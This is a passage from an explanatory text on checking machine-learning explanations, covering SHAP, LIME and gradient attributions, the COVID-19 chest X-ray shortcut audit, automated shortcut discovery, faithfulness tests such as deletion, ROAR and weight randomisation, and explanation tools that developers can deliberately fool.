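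SHAP's weights for the variants follow from Shapley's rule, whereas a LIME user chooses how quickly a variant's weight falls with its distance from the patient. If the four combinations in the toy example count equally, LIME gives 0.35 and 0.45, the same as SHAP. If LIME uses only the patient and the variants that differ from her in one input, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 0.9, more than the actual rise of 0.8.

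Gradient methods need white-box access because they use the network's internal calculations to find how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. They are popular for images because they score every pixel without hiding patches one after another. The result is a *saliency map*, a picture in which brighter areas have higher scores. When the output is already close to its maximum, a plain gradient can mislead by giving strong evidence a score near zero, since slightly more of that evidence would barely change the output.

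Integrated Gradients deals with this by changing the baseline gradually into the case and adding up the gradients along the way. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used for their audit of X-ray models, repeats the process over many baselines:

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here x is the image, x′ is a baseline drawn at random from a background set, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a point lies along the path from x′ to x. The fraction is the gradient for pixel i at that point, and E is the average over all the draws.

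Applying gradients to the toy model requires letting its inputs take in-between values. One formula that fits all four outputs is f = 0.1 + 0.3o + 0.4p + 0.1op, where o is the opacity and p is the portable scanner. Its gradient with respect to the opacity is 0.3 + 0.1p.

| Method | What it measures | Opacity | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average change over all orders of adding the inputs | 0.35 | 0.45 |
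| LIME, nearest variants only | Slopes of a straight-line fit around the patient | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change at the patient's own values | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | Effect built up along the path from the baseline | 0.35 | 0.45 |

All four methods rank the scanner first, but this model is very simple. In a real network, the methods can rank different inputs first, and the scores need to be tested for faithfulness before anyone relies on them.

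### The COVID-19 X-ray audit

The toy model has an input labelled "portable scanner", but a real X-ray model receives only pixels. A saliency map can show that a corner of the image mattered, but a person still has to work out what is there and why it might predict disease.

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that many groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, would then perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers generally published directions for making their models instead of the trained models, so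 his team built its own, making hundreds of versions to account for random variation in training.

DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the common way, combining 408 images from a COVID-19 collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. For the second, they sought better-matched sources and took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the first and second datasets had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995, respectively, on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

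Model complexity did not explain the drop, because simpler models lost just as much performance. Different definitions of a positive case did not explain it either. Patients in published figures tend to have visible signs of disease, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test, but the drop remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

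The saliency maps suggested a reason for it. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. In one positive image the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only bright area was the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. The maps used negative images from the training data as baselines. The team repeated several maps with baselines from the other dataset and got similar results, so the choice of baseline probably did not create the pattern.

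DeGrave and colleagues then tested these leads by editing images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Putting the positive image's marker in the negative image raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The swap lowered the prediction for the positive image only slightly, from almost 100% to about 99%. Both changes were larger than nearly all those from random patches. The marker clearly affected the predictions, but the positive image must have contained other cues that were enough for a positive prediction without it.

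One of those cues may have been the patient's position. Shoulders tended to appear at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When the team moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, though the predicted probability was still below 1%.

Saliency maps show where a cue is but not which of its features matter, so the team also trained generative networks to turn negative images into ones that resembled positive images, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also altered markers and the borders of the image. The classifiers usually labeled a converted image as the class it had been made to resemble, which confirmed that they relied on features the conversion had changed. Because the lungs and markers changed together, this test couldn't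 separate their effects, but the marker swaps could.

Even the scores on outside images probably overstated how well the models detected COVID-19. The shoulders differed in the same way in both datasets, so a model could use them in either. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably inferred that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they didn't measure the share directly.

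The study appeared in a journal in 2021, and later work suggests that the problem lay mainly in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each trained to recognise one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut exists in that dataset. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, and that the problem goes beyond COVID-19. The advice in Physics World is that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative images, so that a model cannot get the answer by recognising the hospital.

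### Finding patterns across many images

People can study a few dozen saliency maps, but a test set may contain thousands. Averaging them into one picture is quick but can hide a shortcut that affects a minority of cases. Suppose a model relies on the lungs in 950 images and on a corner marker in the other 50. The corner would be so faint in the average map that a tester could easily mistake it for noise.

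In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a better method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, which shrinks the attribution maps and uses a clustering program to group similar ones. People then inspect each group instead of each image. In the example, the 50 images would ideally form their own group, and a tester would quickly notice that their maps all highlight the marker. The program can't distinguish a shortcut from a sound strategy, so a person has to judge every group.

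Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate part of that judgement when the tester already suspects a particular cue. Suppose the suspicion is that a model for detecting fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The tester trains two more networks on data in which sex and disease are approximately unrelated. One, the reference model, predicts the disease, and the other predicts the patient's sex.
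2. Software makes an attribution map of each test image for all three models, divides the maps into a grid, and ranks the squares from least to most important.
3. It removes from the suspect model's ranking whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, and does the same to the sex model's ranking. If the remainders are correlated, the suspect model and the sex model emphasise similar places that looking for disease doesn't explain.
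4. It works out how much each square adds to that correlation, which gives a shortcut map for the image. A similar comparison with the reference model gives a map of the squares that support the proper task.
5. It groups images whose pairs of maps are alike.

Achara and colleagues tried this on five image datasets in which they had deliberately created a false association. In their chest X-ray data, fluid appeared in 90% of the training images of women and 10% of those of men. The resulting models' accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and disease, depending on the type of network, compared with 10 to 12 points for the reference models. The task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps concentrated on the shadow of the breast or on areas below the lungs.

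The groups also help a tester decide which images to check by hand. The researchers calculated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained considerably more than 20% of the errors. In one dataset of faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the training data were women. The model misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of one group. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair.

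Hiding parts of the images gave more mixed evidence. On pictures of birds, one type of network lost 26.5 points of accuracy when the researchers covered the squares that supported the proper task, compared with 8.7 points for random squares. Covering the shortcut squares raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but the gap between subgroups still grew slightly. On tissue samples from different hospitals, covering the shortcut squares lowered accuracy and widened the gap. Differences in staining or scanner settings can spread across a whole image, so there may be no separate area to cover. Zech and colleagues had found the same difficulty with X-rays, where most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

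A bright square on a shortcut map can mean either that the suspect model and the sex model both gave the square more importance than expected, or that both gave it less. Achara and colleagues therefore warn against treating the maps as a direct measure of what caused a prediction.

The method can test only one suspected cue at a time, and it needs data that record the cue. A tester with such data could find the gap between men and women just by counting errors in each group. The maps also show where the shortcut lies and which images to look at first. They don't help with cues that nobody has thought of, and how often explanations expose such cues is a separate question.

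### Proposing and testing cues in text

Text models have shortcuts too, and the search for possible shortcuts is easier to automate in text because a computer can check exactly whether a word or pattern is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a system called *UNMASK* in which a language model suggests the cues, so people don't have to think of them in advance. They tested it mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older language models that they had trained as classifiers.

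The classifier was given two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and had to decide whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. In the training data, hypotheses that contain words such as "not" or "never" often contradict the premise. A classifier can therefore do well by looking for those words without comparing the sentences.

**Proposing a cue.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read batches of training examples without their labels and suggested surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. Of its 625 suggestions, 172 remained after the system repaired or rejected faulty code and removed duplicates. The researchers kept those with a statistically reliable link to one of the labels, confirmed the link on a separate part of the data, and selected ten.

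At this stage the evidence concerns only the data. A pattern may predict the label perfectly well without the classifier having learned it.

**Looking where the cue is wrong.** If "not" appears in a real contradiction, a classifier gives the same answer whether it follows the word or understands the sentences. The useful examples are those where the cue is present but the true label is different. For instance, "The shop stayed shut all day" implies "The shop did not open", and a classifier that follows the word "not" will wrongly call this a contradiction. The system therefore compares two rates:

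- how often the classifier predicts the cue's usual label when the cue is present but that label is wrong;
- how often it predicts the same label when the cue is absent.

If the first rate is clearly higher, the cue moves on to the next stage. All ten cues passed for both classifiers, so the check was a weak filter here. A cue can pass without causing the errors itself, for example if it tends to appear alongside another cue that does.

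GPT-4o next rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. Given the premise "The shop opened at nine", it might change the hypothesis "The shop did not open until noon" to "The shop stayed shut until noon", which still contradicts the premise. The line of code checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the correct label had not changed. The researchers counted a cue as confirmed if removing it lowered the predicted probability of its usual label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change was statistically significant.

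The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. The table lists five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a ratio of 1 would mean no association.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average change after the edit | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
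| The sentences share more than two words | Implied | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negative word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 points | BERT only |
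| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Three cues affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. Statistics on the data alone could not have shown that difference, so a tester has to repeat the check for each model.

The cue in the last row of the table is better described as "not confirmed" than as "not used". Ravuru and Srivastava take the result as evidence that a strong association in the data need not lead a model to use a cue. But this cue is rare, and only 27 edited pairs were available to test it. By their own calculation, a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect they observed. The average fall of 7.4 points was also larger than for two of the cues they confirmed for BERT.

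As a control, the researchers applied the system to film reviews, where the classifier had to decide whether the writer liked the film. The system found words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that predicted the label well, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 cues it could test. The researchers had expected this, because such words are proper evidence of the writer's opinion. The result comes from one training run of BERT on each of two datasets.

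However, the system can't always distinguish proper cues from improper ones. On a dataset of online comments, it confirmed ten cues for a classifier of toxic language. Six included terms for religious, racial or sexual identity, and removing them typically lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 percentage points. Treating the mention of a religion as a sign of abuse is an obvious fault. But the cue with the largest effect, about 67 points, was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. Someone who knows the classifier's purpose has to decide which cues should not count.

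The confirmed cues can also guide repairs. The researchers retrained BERT to rely less on them and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written so that shared words are not a reliable sign that the premise implies the hypothesis. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65% and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary held-out test by no more than 1.2 points. For the toxicity classifier, accuracy in the lowest-scoring group rose from 59% to 72%, close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with groups labelled by hand.

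The edits can introduce errors. A reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 properly removed the cue. But rewriting a sentence changes more than one thing about it, and when an example contained several cues, the system usually removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured change as an upper limit on what any single cue contributes. The system also misses cues that a line of code can't express, such as a topic or a writing style.

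A full search on the sentence task cost about $9.54 in language model use, so money is unlikely to stop a developer from trying it. The first stages need only a dataset, and the researchers also ran them on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers used to evaluate the models that score language models' replies during training. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This is a strong pattern in the data, but the researchers had no model to test, so they couldn't say whether any model had learned to follow it.

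## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

The toy scanner model has only four possible outputs, so anyone can check an explanation of it by hand, but this is impossible for a network that reads thousands of pixels. Attribution software will produce scores for the network whether or not they are right, so a tester has to compare them with how the network behaves before using them.

### Why a convincing explanation may be false

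Suppose the patient from the earlier example, who has both a lung opacity and a portable scan, really does have pneumonia, and the software explains the model's output of 0.9 by highlighting the opacity. The decision is accurate, and the explanation is plausible, meaning it matches what a knowledgeable person would expect. But the explanation isn't faithful, because the scanner contributed more to the output. The explanation would have been faithful if the software had highlighted the scanner, but a radiologist might well have thought the software was broken.

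Plausibility is therefore a poor guide for anyone looking for shortcuts, because if a model relies on one, a sensible-looking explanation is probably false. Even so, researchers often graded saliency maps by comparing them with outlines that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would then score lower because the road is outside the car's outline.

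Measures of decision accuracy are well established, but when Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021, researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Many of these measures involve changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the input that an explanation ranks highest and checks how far the output falls. In the toy model, replacing the portable scan with a fixed one lowers the patient's output from 0.9 to 0.4. Removing the opacity instead lowers it only to 0.5. Replacing the scan has the larger effect, so an explanation that names the opacity as the main cause fails the test.

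Like SHAP, the test must replace whatever it removes with another value, and a poor choice can hide the shortcut here too. If the hospital owns only portable scanners and the tester therefore replaces "portable" with "portable", the output doesn't change and the false explanation passes the test.

Removing a cue can also have little effect because another cue is enough on its own. In the COVID-19 audit, removing the side marker from a positive image barely changed the prediction, but adding the marker to a negative image changed it greatly. A tester who tried only removal would have concluded that the marker hardly mattered.

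Petsiuk and colleagues extend the idea to a whole ranking of pixels. Their deletion score comes from removing pixels in order of importance, plotting the output against the fraction removed, and measuring the area under the curve:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with its top fraction t removed) dt

A faithful ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a low score is good. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order:

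Insertion = ∫₀¹ f(blank image with the top fraction t of x restored) dt

A high score is good here. The toy model has only two inputs, so each curve has three points joined by straight lines.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner first | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Opacity first | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.45 |

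Both scores favour the order that puts the scanner first. A score of 0.45 means little by itself because it depends on the model as well as the explanation, so testers compare it with the score for a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does this for SHAP explanations of 30 sales forecasts. SHAP's order beat a random one by an average of 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant across all five draws of SHAP's background sample. The result supports SHAP on average for these forecasts, though the insertion gap varied considerably between forecasts.

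*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 0.05 for the better order in the toy model and −0.05 for the worse one. It also uses the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. If the toy model predicted pneumonia for any output above 0.45, removing the scanner alone would change the prediction, but removing the opacity alone would not.

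Another check tests only whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. This is too easy to pass to be very useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to satisfy this condition pass trivially. In the toy model, an explanation that gave 0.8 to the opacity and nothing to the scanner would also pass.

### Unnatural inputs

An X-ray with a thousand small squares greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the tester can't be sure whether the network needed the missing pixels or the damage itself caused the drop. Petsiuk and colleagues knew of this problem. They warn that if a tester adds pixels to a plain background and the pixels happen to form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion.

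*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each picture reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it. A deletion test on that network would have shown a large drop in accuracy whichever pixels the explanation had picked.

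Their remedy is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% with a fixed value, and repeat for larger fractions up to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch at each level and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues also tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the answer. They deliberately ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still dropped quickly, so the ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless inputs, three quarters of the total, had been removed.

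Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method did no better on photographs than random rankings. Two methods that combine estimates from many noisy copies of a picture did much better. The experiment needed 540 modified datasets and five networks for each, which would cost far more than most organisations could spend on checking one model.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. A model may rely entirely on the first of the two hospital record entries that always agree, "portable scanner" and "scanned at the bedside". If a tester removes that entry and retrains, the new model can use the second and do just as well, so the first will look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant inputs can hide a fall in accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained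 network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered data. The retrained network's accuracy therefore reflects what the data contain, which may differ from what the original model used, so ROAR is better suited to comparing attribution methods than to clearing a particular model for release.

Filling in removed pixels with a fixed value can also distort the test. If an explanation selects exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network could learn to recognise the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes later variants, including Remove-and-Debias, that followed such criticism of fixed values. The effect of deletion also depends on the type of network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, kept its prediction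 even after large parts of the image were removed, while an older kind of network changed its prediction sooner. Deletion may therefore need less correction for some models than for others.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the choice of what replaces removed pixels can determine which attribution method ranks first. They scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and varied only the replacement, such as noise, a single colour or the local average, and the deletion rankings changed substantially.

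The same thing happens even in a linear model, where anyone can see how the output is calculated. Suppose one input has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.2, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 2. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.6 and 2 respectively, so the second input appears more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the output three times as much for the first input, so the first appears more important. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients gets the best possible deletion score when inputs are set to zero, and that plain gradients do when noise is added.

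Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 fill-in values because about 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still highly unnatural. This is worrying because it means the score largely rewarded methods that quickly made the image recognisable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already argued for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. A tester who follows that advice gets more realistic images but a ranking that depends more on the fill-in value.

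Picard and colleagues looked for a fill-in value that removes information without making the image too strange, but none of the usual values did both. Networks often classified an image confidently even when it was entirely filler. The researchers propose generating a filler image for each network that leaves the features in its second-to-last layer at zero. This balances the two aims better but requires white-box access. With black-box access, a tester can at least repeat the deletion test with several fill-in values and distrust any conclusion that depends on which value is used.

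### Scrambling the weights

A quicker check tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so if a saliency map stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the map can't be describing what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until every layer was random. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels, because it has learned nothing about how the pictures relate to those labels.

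Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses activity and gradients late in the network to mark broad regions. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing gradients back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers the researchers had scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed the test.

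The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any model. This helps explain why people found them convincing. An outline of a bird seems like a good explanation of the answer "bird", even though it would look just as good for a network that had learned nothing.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several parts of the network, and the pixels stayed in a similar order of importance when the comparison ignored whether each one counted for or against the answer. When the comparison took this into account, the similarity disappeared almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so the shape of the picture shows through even when the gradients are meaningless, and someone judging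 by eye could mistake a scrambled network for a working one.

Later researchers questioned how general these verdicts are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. The paper uses images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

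A method can pass this check without being any good. Software that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because the speckle would change whenever the weights did. The check is useful for rejecting a method on a particular task, and researchers still run it on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but a tester who wants to know whether a map is right also needs other tests.

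### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. To compare explanations, the data scientists looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. They rarely compared the scores themselves, because LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares are on different scales.

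Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model rated a loan applicant as risky:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, raises risk | Debt, raises risk |
| 2 | Income, lowers risk | Postcode, raises risk |
| 3 | Age, raises risk | Income, raises risk |

*Feature agreement* is the share of the top inputs that appear in both lists, here two out of three. *Rank agreement* counts only inputs in the same position in both lists, here only debt, so it is one out of three. *Sign agreement* counts only shared inputs that push in the same direction, which is again only debt. A fourth measure requires both the same position and the same direction. Two more compare how the methods order a longer list of inputs, one by rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order.

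The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One model predicted a criminal defendant's risk rating from seven inputs, and they examined the five inputs each method ranked highest. Feature agreement, the share of these top inputs that two methods have in common, was higher than most of the other measures, but chance explains part of this. Two methods that each picked five of the seven inputs at random would share 71% of their picks on average, but would put the same input in a given position only 14% of the time.

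The methods agreed much less on news articles, where every word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, perhaps because both work by hiding regions and observing the output. But two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had almost no rank correlation across pixels (0.001).

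In a second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. The most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it, and that one explanation fitted the person's intuition. People who choose by intuition pick the more plausible explanation, which is a bad way to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring faithfulness to resolve them.

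When two explanation methods conflict, a tester should first check that they measure the same thing. Even two runs of SHAP can conflict if they use different baselines. Using the same baseline, output and grouping of related inputs may remove the conflict.

When two explanation methods disagree, the tester can change the disputed inputs directly. Suppose one method attributes a decision mainly to an applicant's postcode and the other to her age. The tester gives 200 applicants different but realistic postcodes, and 31 decisions change. Realistic changes to age alter only four. These figures support the first method, at least on whether changing the input alone changes decisions. Where either input might be enough to sustain a decision without the other, the tester should also change both together. If these tests don't settle the disagreement, it is more honest to report it than to choose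 one method.

Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making such agreement one of the aims of training. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods with the same unsuitable baseline can agree perfectly and both miss the scanner.

### When the measures disagree

Testers may measure faithfulness to settle such a conflict, but the measures can conflict too. One of them, *infidelity*, is based on predicting how much the output will fall when a tester removes some inputs. The predicted fall is the sum of the removed inputs' scores. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better. The table gives the infidelity of SHAP and of the version of LIME that used only the nearest variants.

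| Removed from the toy patient | Actual fall | Predicted by SHAP | Predicted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Opacity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

For the same model and the same two explanations, the choice of test changes which explanation scores better. If the tester removes only one input at a time, LIME has no error and SHAP has a slight one. If the tester counts all three removals equally, SHAP's average error is 0.0017 and LIME's is 0.0033.

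Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight measures and conclude that they differ because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation should tell the user. It might mean that the decision depends on the named inputs, that those inputs would be enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effect of a change. On this view, no measure is correct in general, and testers should choose one based on how people will use the explanation.

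American lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored, so lenders have a legal duty to give faithful explanations. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved one, using Shapley's rule to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

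In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall if only this factor is corrected | Points left if only this factor is adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
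| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, which have the largest shares, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. The last two columns correspond to two common measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when the named inputs are removed, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when all the other inputs are removed. Comprehensiveness ranks a short credit history above missed payments, and sufficiency ranks them in the opposite order.

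If an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't conclude that lenders should always rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. They are firmer that the comparison applicant should be someone just above the pass mark, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

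Another way to judge a measure is to try it on cases where the right answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests measures this way on explanations that language models write in words. It edits a model so that it is known which of two explanations matches the model's behaviour, then counts how often a measure scores the faithful one higher. It calls this proportion *diagnosticity*, which would be about 0.5 for a measure that scored at random. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tries comprehensiveness and sufficiency on models trained on data in which neither the words nor their positions indicate the answer. The paper expected these measures to work poorly, since such a model has no real cue for an explanation to find.

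Such benchmarks matter because faithfulness measures often disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite results for about 48% of written explanations for a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four language models. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's report that an explanation passed "a faithfulness test" unless the developer names the test and the fill-in value and explains why they were chosen.

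### Explanations made to look innocent

So far the false explanations have been accidents. A developer can also produce one deliberately, by changing the model where the explanation software looks and leaving it alone where real people are. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, demonstrate this with partial dependence plots, which are popular global explanations. To show the effect of age on an insurance model, the software sets every customer's age to 20 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 21 and so on:

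PD(a) = (1/n) Σ f(a, zⱼ)

Here a is the age, n is the number of customers, and zⱼ is everything else in customer j's record. The calculation inevitably includes people who don't exist, such as 20-year-olds with decades of driving experience.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, half of them young with little experience and half older with long experience.

| Age and experience | Real customers | Original price | Price after the change |
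|---|---|---|---|
| Young, little | 50 | $800 | $800 |
| Older, long | 50 | $400 | $400 |
| Young, long | 0 | $800 | $400 |
| Older, little | 0 | $400 | $800 |

With the original model, the plot shows average prices of $800 for young drivers and $400 for older ones. After the change, both averages are $600 and the plot is flat, even though no customer's price has changed. A test on held-out data would not detect the change, because that data also contains only real customers.

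Xin and colleagues did this on a car insurance dataset and on the criminal-risk data, and kept almost all of the original models' predictions. A few predictions may change because real data are less tidy than the example. LIME and the general form of SHAP share the same weakness, since they also query the model about made-up cases, and Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work showing that both can be fooled. A deletion test that creates unrealistic inputs could be fooled in the same way.

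Huang and Hooker, writing for business leaders on the Wharton School's website, recommend that organisations compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of people, such as age bands. In the example, this would immediately reveal the gap between $800 and $400. They also advise organisations to ask whether a tool tests the model on realistic inputs, check the tool's results against other methods and individual cases, and employ people who can challenge a clean-looking plot.

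Comparing real groups is the strongest of these defences because the developer can't defeat it without changing the model's decisions. But it doesn't show why the groups differ. In the example, every young driver is also inexperienced, so the real prices alone can't show whether the model charges for age or for inexperience. If the insurer's rules allow one and forbid the other, it would need to find customers who don't fit this pattern and check their prices individually.

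## How often explanations expose a fault nobody was looking for

A faithful explanation exposes a shortcut only if someone notices the shortcut in it, which people sometimes do. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as an effect of treatment, and saliency maps led DeGrave and colleagues to the side markers on chest X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar case with a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, so the model could go wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits.

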